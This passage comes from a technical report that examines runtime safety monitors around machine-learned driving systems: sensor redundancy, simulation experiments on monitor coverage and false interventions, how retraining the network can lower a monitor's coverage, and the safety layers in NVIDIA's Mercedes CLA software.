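Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that a monitor may not perform well enough for an autonomous vehicle. Instead of a monitor, or in addition to one, they suggest combining several sensors into one model of the surroundings and comparing each new measurement with the model's prediction. If five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, at least three of them will detect any given object 99.1% of the time.

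The improvement shrinks quickly if the sensors are not independent. Suppose all five miss the same 5% of objects, perhaps because they were missing from the training data, and fail independently on the rest. Each sensor still detects 90% overall, but the majority detects only about 94.9%, missing six times as many objects as it would if all failures were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues expect rain to be less of a problem than gaps in the training data, because errors in rain tend to differ between sensors, so comparing the sensors can expose them.

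In the 2020 TIGARS report, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend basing assumptions about correlated failures on experimental data where possible. They also advise weighing the benefit of diverse channels against the extra complexity and the additional ways to attack the system. For instance, a LiDAR monitor with its own computer needs its own software updates, and an attacker who gains control of it can make the car brake.

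One example claim in the 2021 templates concerns two algorithms with separate cameras, each of which detects 85% of vehicles. The claimed probability that both miss a given vehicle is 2%. This is roughly 15% of 15%, so it is valid only if the misses are independent, and the templates require an analysis of test results to show that they are. If both algorithms miss the same vehicles, the probability is 15%. The manufacturer therefore needs data from running both algorithms on the same scenes, to count the vehicles that neither detects.

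## Simulation experiments on how many errors monitors catch

In a simulator, engineers can let errors end in crashes. They can also run a learned component through the same dangerous scenes with and without its monitor to see what the monitor prevents. How well the results apply to real driving depends mainly on where the errors come from. In most of the experiments below, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and in some they ran no learned component.

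### Braking for a car that the detector has missed

*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) paired Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, with a supervisor based on Depth Clustering, a non-learned LiDAR program. The same University of Illinois group had worked out the program's guarantees earlier. In the LGSVL driving simulator, Depth Clustering worked from simulated laser returns rather than the simulator's own list of objects. *Perception Simplex*, a closely related design from the group, uses Depth Clustering for the same purpose.

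The supervisor compares the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds with those that Apollo reports. If one is missing from Apollo's list, the supervisor calculates whether the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop. If so, the supervisor brakes hard. Otherwise it only informs Apollo.

In the test scene, the car approaches a stationary vehicle in its lane. Bansal and colleagues combined eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, with ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, and ran each combination ten times. This gave 800 runs for each of four set-ups:

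- Apollo drives alone, as the baseline.
- Apollo fails at the start and the supervisor brakes at once, which shows the best result that braking can achieve.
- Apollo drives, but the researchers insert a fault that makes the supervisor treat the vehicle as missing from Apollo's list.
- Apollo drives with the supervisor and without an inserted fault.

With the simulated scanner, Depth Clustering is certain to detect the back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 metres high, only within about 21 metres. A vehicle braking at 7.5 m/s² can stop in that distance if it is travelling at no more than 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Below this speed, the supervisor with inserted faults performed as well as immediate braking, as expected from the guarantee.

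Above the limit, the supervisor still prevented some collisions, partly because Depth Clustering often detects obstacles beyond its guaranteed range and partly because false detections made the car brake early. Every run contained an obstacle, so early braking could only help, and the experiment could not measure how often the supervisor would stop a car on a clear road.

The speed limit is also based on a delay of only 0.01 seconds between measurement and brake command. In the slowest cases, Depth Clustering alone took 0.038 seconds. This longer delay barely lowers the limit, but brakes also need time to build up pressure. With a total delay of half a second, the limit falls to about 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

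The limit also applies on motorways, and bad weather lowers it. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a third of the clear-weather limit is low enough in haze and a tenth in dense fog, which is roughly 20 and 6 km/h for this car. The supervisor also ends the journey when it intervenes, because it can only stop behind the stationary vehicle, whereas Apollo can steer around it and drive on.

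The researchers inserted the fault in the supervisor itself, at the point where it handles differences between the two lists, so Apollo's detector did not have to miss anything in these runs. The experiment therefore tests whether Depth Clustering detects the vehicle and the car brakes in time. It does not test whether the supervisor would recognise a real error, such as Apollo reporting the vehicle two metres to the side, or measure what share of Apollo's own errors would be caught.

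The supervisor also does not intervene when Apollo reports an obstacle but drives into it anyway because of a planning error. Bansal and colleagues defend this with the example of a deer that jumps onto the road. Once Apollo has detected the deer, the supervisor releases the brake even if the car will hit it, because hitting the deer may be safer than colliding with other traffic and the supervisor cannot determine which is worse. But information from the learned component can then prevent the supervisor from braking, which is the dependence that a cautious design avoids.

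### Wrong positions and speeds

A detector can also report an object in the wrong place or at the wrong speed. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, from Intel's research laboratories, looks for such errors with two checks, neither of which uses machine learning.

The sensor check compares the reported objects with a LiDAR occupancy grid that covers 100 by 100 metres around the car. It raises an alarm if an occupied cell lies outside every reported object, or if a reported object contains no occupied cell. The plausibility check needs no sensor of its own. It uses an object's last reported position, speed and heading to predict its position at the next time step, and compares the prediction with the next report. It also rejects accelerations above 7 m/s² and impossibly sharp turns.

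To test the monitor, the Intel researchers took the exact list of objects from the CARLA simulator, falsified some entries and passed the list to the monitor. No learned detector was running, and the plausibility check used simulator data that were perfect apart from the inserted errors and noise. The researchers aimed to detect position errors of about 1 metre, roughly half a lane width, and speed errors of about 3 m/s.

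| Inserted error | Smallest size the monitor detected reliably | Which check detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Position, permanent | 0.7 m with cells of 0.5 m, or 0.4 m with cells of 0.2 m | Sensor check |
| Position, brief | about 0.4 m | Plausibility check |
| Speed, brief | about 2 m/s | Plausibility check |
| Speed, permanent | about 6 m/s | Plausibility check |

The monitor missed the target only for permanent speed errors. If a detector always reports a car as 5 m/s too fast, the reported speeds are consistent with each other and imply no impossible acceleration. The error can be detected only because the car covers less ground between two reports than its reported speed implies, and over short intervals this difference is too small to distinguish from measurement noise. In the earlier RSS example, an error of this size left the rear car 11 metres too close, and this monitor would probably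 miss it if it were permanent.

The sensor check found about 90% of large position errors at a simulated junction, and about the same share in real LiDAR recordings from the nuScenes dataset. It missed the rest mainly because other objects hid the falsified ones from the laser. The researchers expect a better result with a real detector, which would not normally report hidden objects.

The plausibility check raised false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of cases. If a case is one object at one time step, a car that tracks 30 objects ten times a second could still get up to 1.5 false alarms per second. The experiment does not show how these would affect the journey, or how many collisions the monitor would prevent, because the researchers tested detection without braking.

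### A supervisor for end-to-end drivers

An end-to-end driver is a network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. In *ARGUS*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one supervisor with three such drivers, TCP, UniAD and VAD, in the CARLA simulator. The drivers made enough errors on their own that the researchers did not need to insert any.

For each planned path, Argus predicts how the car and everything around it will move over the next three seconds. It assumes that vehicles keep their steering and acceleration constant and that pedestrians keep walking in a straight line. It also enlarges the outlines of all road users to allow for mistakes. If two outlines overlap and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future, Argus records a warning. In the standard setting, four warnings in the last five checks trigger a takeover.

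A rule-based driving program then takes control. It keeps its distance from other road users, steers around stationary obstacles and stops at red lights and stop signs. It returns control to the network once Argus has found no danger in 20 consecutive checks of the network's plans. Argus also takes over when the car has stopped for no valid reason.

These rules are conventional, but they require the positions of surrounding objects. Argus gets these from BEVFormer, a neural network that combines images from several cameras, so the channel as a whole still depends on machine learning. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that received exact positions from the simulator. The table shows collisions per kilometre on 220 test routes.

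| Driver | Without Argus | Argus with BEVFormer | Argus with exact simulator data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

Argus reduced the collision rate by an average of 51% with BEVFormer's perception and 57% with exact data, so most of the remaining collisions had causes other than BEVFormer's mistakes. Perception mattered more for red lights and stop signs, where exact data raised the reduction in violations from 51% to 100%.

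The three drivers performed poorly on their own, even for routes designed to be hazardous. They completed only 14% to 17% of the routes without a violation, compared with 33% to 40% with Argus. These results do not show how much Argus would help a driver that rarely makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues also report that Argus improved the benchmark's driving score by 150%. That is the average of a 54% improvement on these routes and a 247% improvement on 20 longer ones, where scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100.

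Argus took over before 94% of violations, but about half the collisions still happened. Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes within three seconds before a violation, so even a takeover a tenth of a second before a crash counts as a correct detection. The fallback program can also fail to avoid the danger. Part of the gap between detections and prevented collisions may arise because cars with Argus got further along their routes and met hazards that cars without it never reached.

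Wang and colleagues argue formally that Argus keeps the car safe if its perception and motion model are accurate. Yet the cars crashed about four times per kilometre even when every position was exact. Either the predicted movements were often wrong or the argument has a gap. The fallback program also calculates its speed with a braking value of 20 m/s², which looks unrealistic because it is about twice what ordinary tyres achieve on a dry road.

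Computation time is another obstacle. Argus took 0.365 seconds per check with BEVFormer, compared with 0.004 seconds when the simulator supplied the positions. If a real car also took 0.365 seconds per check and ran the checks one after another, four warnings would take almost 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 22 metres.

Published research has not settled how to guarantee the safety of end-to-end driving systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists safety assurance during operation among the field's open challenges. The survey leaves out proprietary systems with too little published detail, so manufacturers may have better methods that outsiders cannot check. Guan and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether a system had a safety wrapper when it earned its score. Otherwise, readers may credit the network with what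 the wrapper did.

### Commands that avoid collisions but fail the journey

A car can avoid every collision and still skip a required stop or drive into a closed area. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor for such errors in the traffic simulator highway-env in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. The monitor predicts several steps ahead where a command would take the car. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to something, enter a restricted area or no longer be able to finish its journey within its budget. The car then slows down and follows its lane.

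The monitor Tsai and Hariri tested uses conventional rules, but their main experiment contains no learned component. The planner was also rule-based, and they inserted faulty commands near checkpoints and restricted areas. They describe no perception step, so the monitor apparently used the simulator's exact data.

Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of 108 journeys with inserted faults, and with the monitor it completed 73%. With three other systems that checked only for immediate driving dangers, it completed between 40% and 48%. Those systems detected none of the faults because they had no rules about checkpoints or restricted areas. In a trial of 36 journeys, Tsai and Hariri replaced the planner with a trained network, which completed 28% alone and 75% with the monitor. However, the researchers had again inserted the faults.

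A monitor that only checked whether the car was breaking a rule at that moment detected 41% of the faults, but the success rate stayed at 44%. By the time it intervened, the car could often no longer complete its journey. When the predictive monitor looked only one step ahead, it detected 97% of the faults, and the success rate was 52%. When it looked eight steps ahead, it detected fewer faults (75%), but the success rate rose to 73%.

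In all 30 journeys that failed despite the monitor, the fallback action had started but did not prevent the failure. Twenty-four of them involved a failure of basic driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the car needs a better fallback that can plan a new route, because most of these failures did not result from a missed fault.

### Why the detection rate is not enough

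Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use three scores, each of which is a share of all test cases:

- **Safety gain** is the share in which the learned component makes an error and the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Residual hazard** is the share in which the component makes an error and the monitor stays silent.
- **Availability cost** is the share in which the component is right but the monitor raises an alarm anyway.

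The detection rate is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard. It equals coverage only if the fallback action always succeeds.

Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors for a network that sometimes fails to detect a stopped car ahead in photographs. One monitor raised alarms at random and the others were learned, so the results provide little evidence about conventional monitors, but they show how the scores work. A neural-network monitor detected 85% of the dangerous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of the images. The random monitor detected 40% and raised false alarms on 43%. The monitor that Salvi and colleagues propose had an availability cost of only 3%, but it detected none of the dangerous misses, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would have the same safety gain and no availability cost.

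Small differences between these monitors mean little because the published values are inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for all monitors tested on the same images, but the sums differ.

Most monitors have a threshold that trades one kind of mistake for the other. Wang and colleagues varied the number of warnings that Argus needs before it takes over from UniAD, with these results on ten routes:

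| Warnings needed | Takeovers that were necessary | Violations preceded by a takeover | Routes completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 67% | 100% | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 57% | 67% | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 60% | 50% | 20% |

Argus detected every violation with each of the first three settings, but the car completed twice as many routes with the third as with the first. Requiring a fifth warning made Argus miss a third of the violations. A single route accounts for ten percentage points in the last column, so the best setting could easily be different on other roads.

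An invented example shows how a higher detection rate can be accompanied by more crashes. In 1,000 simulated runs, the learned component makes a hazardous error in 100 and drives safely in the other 900. Each error causes a crash unless the supervisor prevents it, and one in 20 false interventions causes a crash because another car is following closely.

| Supervisor | Errors detected | Crashes averted | False interventions | Crashes they cause | Total crashes |
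|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A | 95 | 60 | 180 | 9 | 49 |
| B | 80 | 76 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Brakes in every run | 100 | 95 | 900 | 45 | 50 |

Supervisor A detects more errors than B, but it detects 35 of them too late and intervenes unnecessarily nine times as often. It is barely better than a supervisor that brakes in every run. Under the definitions of Salvi and colleagues, A still has the higher safety gain, 0.095 compared with 0.080, because that score counts alarms. A's higher availability cost, 0.18 compared with 0.02, reflects its unnecessary interventions, but neither score accounts for its late detections.

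Even B might do harm on a real road. Its false interventions cause about one crash in 900 safe situations, which is acceptable in the simulation only because one run in ten contains an error. If fewer than about one situation in 700 contained an error, B would cause more crashes than it prevents. Tests with many errors therefore make a monitor look better than it would be with a learned component that rarely makes errors. To estimate false interventions, engineers also need long simulations of ordinary traffic in which following drivers react realistically.

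### What inserted errors can show about the road

The simplest way to insert errors is to falsify each object with the same probability, as the Intel researchers did in some of their tests. Every scene is then equally hard for the simulated detector, so the covariance between its failures and the monitor's is zero, regardless of its value on the road. In the earlier example of easy and hard situations, engineers who inserted errors evenly would measure a coverage of about 94% instead of 54%.

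The form of the errors matters as much as where they occur. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of brief speed errors but only 5% of permanent ones. It would then catch 86% of inserted errors if nine out of ten were brief, but only 14% of real errors if nine out of ten were permanent. Both figures are correct for their own mix, so engineers need data on how long the detector's real errors last before they can use either one.

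Wang and colleagues let the networks make their own errors, so they did not have to guess what form the errors would take. But they had trained all three drivers on data from CARLA, and a network trained on real images may fail in different scenes. Guan and colleagues warn that simulations with reacting traffic are not enough to establish that results carry over to real roads, or how a driver handles rare things that exist only there. Recordings of real traffic have more realistic images, but the other cars in them do not react to what the tested car does. If the supervisor brakes without cause, a recording cannot show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

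Inserted errors are more useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses than for proving its coverage. If a monitor misses an inserted error that could plausibly happen on the road, engineers have found a real gap, however rare the error is. They can also use inserted errors to measure how long detection and braking take, or to check a proven limit at many speeds and distances, as Bansal and colleagues did. But all 800 runs in each of Bansal and colleagues' set-ups had a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, so they cannot replace the 299 separate errors needed to demonstrate 99% coverage.

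Engineers could make the experiments more realistic by recording a detector's mistakes on the road and replaying them in the simulator with the same weather, position and duration. They would have to find the mistakes without using the monitor, because otherwise they would leave out those that the monitor also missed.

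## What happens to a monitor's coverage when the learned component is retrained

Developers of automated cars keep retraining their driving networks on data from their fleets. Each new version makes different errors, and because a monitor's coverage depends on the learned component as well as the monitor, a figure measured on the old version may be wrong for the new one. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found no earlier study of this question and measured how wrong such figures can be in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

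### One driver at five stages of training

The driver was a single network that handled everything from perception to control of the car. It learned by reinforcement, trying out actions in the CARLA simulator and receiving rewards for good ones. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each saved version as a separate driver.

The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It compared two successive LiDAR scans to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop safely.

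Each of the five drivers drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered every combination of 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The simulator ran every scenario twice. In the first run, the network drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, and the simulator recorded the network's commands. In the second, the simulator replayed the same commands with the monitor active, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car so much that it never met the hazard. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in two seconds, which is enough distance to stop for a stationary obstacle.

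Coverage was the share of the recorded crashes that braking prevented. In default traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often. Over 100 km, the stage 2 network would have crashed 50 times, and the monitor prevented 38 of those crashes. The stage 5 network would have crashed 29 times, and the monitor prevented between 16 and 17. On balance, the extra training removed only crashes that the monitor was already preventing.

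With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels.

A manufacturer that measured coverage at stage 2 and reused the figure at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four levels. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

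With the monitor, stage 5 was safer than stage 4 at every traffic level, so engineers who compared only those two versions would have seen an improvement. They would have noticed the problem only by comparing stage 5 with stage 2, the safest version so far.

### How much better the new version has to be

Leaving false interventions aside, the earlier formula for the crash rate implies that retraining makes the car safer only if

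new error rate × (1 − new coverage) < old error rate × (1 − old coverage)

or, rearranged,

new error rate / old error rate < (1 − old coverage) / (1 − new coverage)

The left side is the share of errors that remains after retraining. The right side is the break-even share, at which the car is exactly as safe as before. For the step from stage 2 to stage 5 in default traffic, the remaining share is 0.29 / 0.50 = 0.58, and the break-even share is 0.24 / 0.43 = 0.56. The new version narrowly fails the test, and it fails more clearly in heavier traffic:

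| Traffic | Remaining share of errors | Break-even share | Change in crash rate with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.58 | 0.56 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.67 | 0.59 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.74 | 0.63 | +18% |
| Twice of both | 0.74 | 0.65 | +14% |

A loss of coverage does not always cancel the benefit of retraining. From stage 1 to stage 5 in default traffic, the remaining share was 0.31, below the break-even share of 0.56, and the crash rate with the monitor fell by 45%.

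The better the monitor, the more a small loss of coverage matters. If coverage drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the retrained component must make no more than a fifth as many errors as before to keep missed errors from increasing. Even a drop to 0.98 cancels the benefit of halving the errors, and it is hard to detect. In a test with 300 errors, the monitor would miss about six instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance.

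A manufacturer that does not retest the monitor cannot rule out that its coverage has dropped to zero. In that case, the break-even share is 1 − old coverage. If the old coverage was 0.99, the new version would have to make 100 times fewer errors than the old one to be as safe alone as the old version was with the monitor.

Comparing the old and new versions also requires counting crashes caused by the monitor's false interventions. Suppose the old version makes 10⁻⁵ hazardous errors per hour, coverage is 0.99, and false interventions cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. Missed errors and these crashes then total 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Retraining halves the errors without changing coverage, but the new version also passes parked cars more closely, which doubles the false interventions, so the total stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues mention that a network could learn bold manoeuvres that it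 would complete safely but that make the monitor brake.

### How far the result carries

Even at its best, the network crashed every 3.4 km in default traffic without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues chose such an immature network because it produced enough crashes to count. A mature network makes far fewer errors, and of different kinds, and its next round of training might raise the monitor's coverage instead of lowering it.

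All five stages also came from one training run. A second run with different random choices could have produced another pattern, and Terrosi and colleagues recommend repeating the training to find out how often coverage falls. They claim only that it can fall, so nobody making a safety argument may assume that this is rare or impossible.

The results have no margins of error, but the number of runs allows a rough check. Each run could end in only one crash, so each stage had at most 600 crashes per traffic level. In default traffic, at most 144 of these got past the monitor at stage 2 and at most 258 at stage 5. Chance alone makes counts of this size vary by at least 6% to 8%, so the 4% rise in the crash rate may not be real. The average rise of 13% over all four traffic levels is better supported. The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is too large to be chance, even if only a quarter of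 the runs ended in a crash.

The experiment also could not show any harm from false interventions, because the monitor was not allowed to brake until a crash was imminent. With twice as many vehicles, it raised a false alarm in 0.4% of simulation steps at stage 1 and in 0.8% to 1% at later stages. At ten steps per second, 0.8% averages one step with a false alarm every 12.5 seconds. Some of these alarms may have been early warnings of real danger, since any alarm more than two seconds before a crash counted as false. Still, a monitor that braked this often would be unusable, and a less sensitive one would probably have lower coverage.

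Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) had given preliminary figures in a workshop presentation of the same title. Coverage fell less in these figures, from 0.82 at stage 2 to 0.74 at stage 5, which gives a break-even share of 0.69. The share of necessary alarms dropped from 63% at stage 1 to 14% at stage 2 and 10% at stage 5. The rate of false alarms did not change between stages 1 and 2, so the first drop occurred because crashes had become rarer.

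### Training with the monitor's help

A manufacturer might want to use the monitor's alarms in training, by penalising the network whenever it triggers one. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether this would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly would, because the network would learn to avoid exactly the errors that the monitor recognises.

Suppose a network makes 100 errors, and the monitor prevents 90 of them from causing a crash. Retraining the network on the alarms removes 80 of those 90 errors and none of the other ten. The network now makes 20 errors, but ten still cause crashes. Coverage has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, and the car crashes as often as before. Passengers benefit from less emergency braking, but the manufacturer cannot claim fewer crashes.

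Engineers can also let the supervisor correct the network's commands during training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes this method for reinforcement learning, where the supervisor is called a *safety filter*. A network trained this way may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. According to the paper, this is not a problem if the filter stays active when the network is in use.

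In a car, this dependence could keep coverage high because the network would keep making errors that the supervisor corrects. The car would then be more dangerous whenever the supervisor failed, for example because the LiDAR was dirty. A high coverage figure is therefore useful only together with the network's own error rate.

### When the car changes and the monitor does not

A monitor can also become less effective because the vehicle has changed. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained a network to steer a simple simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal. A *shield*, which is a supervisor that changes an unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe, kept the distance to each obstacle above

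braking distance = m v² / (2F)

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force.

The researchers trained the network with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, in the simulator's units. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the force from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran five trained networks for 100 episodes at each setting.

While the shield used the original values, the vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when its brakes were weaker or its mass was greater than those values specified. If the braking force halves, for example, the vehicle needs twice the stopping distance the shield calculates. Once Stolz and colleagues gave the shield the correct values, the vehicle had no collisions at any setting. The shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. With strong brakes, it restricted the network less, and the vehicle reached its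 goal more often.

The same mistake could occur in a car whose monitor calculates braking distance from an assumed deceleration of 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the monitor starts braking 33 metres before an obstacle. If a heavy trailer or worn brakes reduce the actual deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

Stolz and colleagues also retrained the network after each change, either briefly or from scratch. At many settings this made little difference to the network's performance, which they attribute partly to the simplicity of the vehicle. Retraining was not needed for safety, because the shield had the exact position of every obstacle and corrected any unsafe command, whichever network proposed it. The LiDAR monitor in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues did not have exact positions, so its coverage depended on which errors the network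 made.

Stolz and colleagues propose keeping a shield up to date by linking its values to the engineering models of the vehicle. If an engineer changes the braking force in one model, a program detects the contradiction and updates the shield. In a car, this works only for changes that somebody has entered. Brake wear, for instance, would first have to be measured, whereas in the experiment the simulator supplied the true values.

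### Retesting after a software update

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) is more optimistic about updates. If an independent monitor guards the system, the safety case can stay the same while the other parts adapt. In its example, a monitor measures the temperature of the water leaving a water heater. The manufacturer has to show that this measurement is reliable and that changes elsewhere cannot interfere with the monitor's response.

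The argument holds for the heater because water can scald only if it is too hot, whatever the controller did. No single measurement covers all the ways a car can crash, so the argument applies to driving only for errors covered by a proof, such as the one for LiDAR obstacle detection.

*The missing link* (2021) offers a template for the safety case of a perception component and expects developers to retrain such components often. To limit the work, the template requires them to recalculate only the component's own error bounds, using the same test data as before. If the safety case also relies on a monitor, they have to recalculate the monitor's coverage too.

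Terrosi and colleagues call for the network and the monitor to be quantitatively assessed together after every change to the network, and acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing them separately. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how an environment will develop, recommends testing updates on a frozen set of scenarios. A frozen set is good for finding old errors that have returned, but it can give a misleading coverage figure.

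Suppose the test set consists of 300 scenes in which the old network made an error. The new network makes an error in 100 of them, and the monitor averts 95, so its coverage on this set is 0.95. But the new network also fails in 50 scenes that the old one handled well, and the monitor averts only 20 of those errors. The monitor's coverage over all 150 errors is 0.77. Engineers therefore have to search for the new network's errors after each retraining, and keep the scenes they use for the final test out of training.

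**Recording the remaining hazards.** Terrosi and colleagues do not break down their crashes by type, but an invented breakdown can reproduce their result for default traffic almost exactly:

| Type of error | Coverage | Stage 2: errors per 100 km | Stage 2: not averted | Stage 5: errors per 100 km | Stage 5: not averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary object ahead | 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 |
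| Vehicle from the side | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 11.2 |
| All | – | 50 | 12 | 29 | 12.7 |

The total number of errors falls by 42%, but the type that the monitor handles badly becomes more frequent. If no type had become more frequent and the coverage of each type had stayed the same, the crash rate could not have risen. A manufacturer that records errors and coverage by type can spot a dangerous update even when the overall error rate falls. It still has to check whether the update changed the coverage within each type, because a new version may drive faster and leave the monitor less time to respond.

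*Towards Safe World Models* recommends logging the model version, the sensor configuration, the reason for each intervention and its result. Fewer interventions after an update may mean that the network drives better, or that it now makes errors the monitor does not detect. To find out which, engineers also need to review crashes and near misses in which the monitor did not intervene.

The monitor's assumptions need rechecking after the network is updated, because an update can invalidate them even if nobody changes the monitor or the brakes. Suppose the new network is larger and takes computing time from a monitor on the same chip, raising the monitor's response time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. In the earlier RSS example with two cars at 20 m/s, the safe gap then grows from 22 metres to nearly 28. If the monitor still calculates the gap with the old response time, it will intervene too late.

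*Towards Safe World Models* also recommends a gradual release and a way to return to the previous version. A small first group of cars can reveal gross mistakes but not a moderate loss of coverage. A hundred cars driving continuously for a month complete 72,000 hours. If none crashes, that is evidence only that the crash rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a limit roughly 400 times the target of 10⁻⁷.

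UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to vehicles that permit software updates, already requires part of this work. According to Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, manufacturers must record which systems or functions each update may affect and confirm that the update has been adequately verified and validated. The regulation's text, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, also addresses modifications after which test results no longer cover the vehicle. By the reasoning of Terrosi and colleagues, the results of a coverage test stop covering the vehicle as soon as the manufacturer retrains the network, so the monitor belongs on the list of affected functions even if its own code is unchanged.

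The United Nations (2026) notified governments of its draft regulation for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. The draft emphasises the safety case and, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, also relies on monitoring in service. A manufacturer that relies on a monitor would have to explain in its safety case why the coverage figure still holds for the current version of the network.

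## Conventional safety layers in cars on sale and in robotaxis

Carmakers and robotaxi operators describe the safety layers around their machine-learned driving functions mainly in announcements, slides and interviews. These usually show what a layer checks, but seldom how many errors it catches, how often it intervenes without cause, or what it shares with the driving function.

The demands on a safety layer also depend on the car's level of automation. In a *Level 2* car, a driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment, so an error that the layer misses need not end in a crash. A *Level 4* car drives itself within its operational design domain, with nobody ready to take over.

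### NVIDIA's two stacks in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The chip maker NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel and adds guardrails. A stack is a set of programs that covers the steps from sensor data to driving commands. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's vice president for cars, claims in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the safety stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

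NVIDIA's managers have given three different explanations of how the car chooses between the two stacks. *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (RoboHorizon, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Sarah Tariq, who runs the driving software, said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the network's. TechInformed (2026) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang on a "policy and safety evaluator" that goes back to the simpler stack when confidence is low. Kani gave an example of a veto to Ksenia Se of the newsletter Turing Post, who rode through San Francisco with him. The network may propose a right turn at a red light because there is a gap in the traffic, and the classical stack blocks the turn if the rules forbid it.

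A single design could combine these methods, but each catches different errors. If the car compares two paths, the result depends on how it weighs comfort against safety. If it switches on low confidence, a network that misses a pedestrian with high confidence stays in control. A veto works however confident the network is, but only against errors that break one of the classical stack's rules. NVIDIA's announcements do not explain how the evaluator decides or whether it is a trained model. According to Constellation Research (2026), Huang lists it separately from the classical tools, so it is probably an arbiter that both stacks depend on.

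The two stacks share most of their equipment. RoboHorizon reports that both run on a single Orin chip, and Se describes a car with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but no LiDAR. Low sun that blinds the front camera could therefore affect both stacks, and an overheated chip could stop both. Kani writes that the CLA has sensor diversity and hardware redundancy but does not specify which parts are duplicated. In a Level 2 car, the driver is the backup for such failures.

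NVIDIA also does not say whether the classical stack uses learned perception, but it seems to. Kani told Se that the stack detects signs and predicts collision risks, and in practice reading a sign in a camera image requires a trained network. If both stacks rely on the same sign detector and it misses a "no right on red" sign, the end-to-end network may turn right on red and the classical stack will not prevent it.

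Se noticed slight "ghost braking", which is braking for no visible reason, and some hesitation during the ride. Either stack could have caused either problem. NVIDIA's announcements include no rate of false interventions and no coverage figure, and outsiders cannot measure coverage themselves. NVIDIA has published a driving model called Alpamayo, but only as a basis for research. According to the company's disclaimer, which Se cites, the model is not a complete driving stack and lacks redundant safety mechanisms. Cars run smaller models derived from larger ones, and coverage measured with the published model might not hold for these smaller models.

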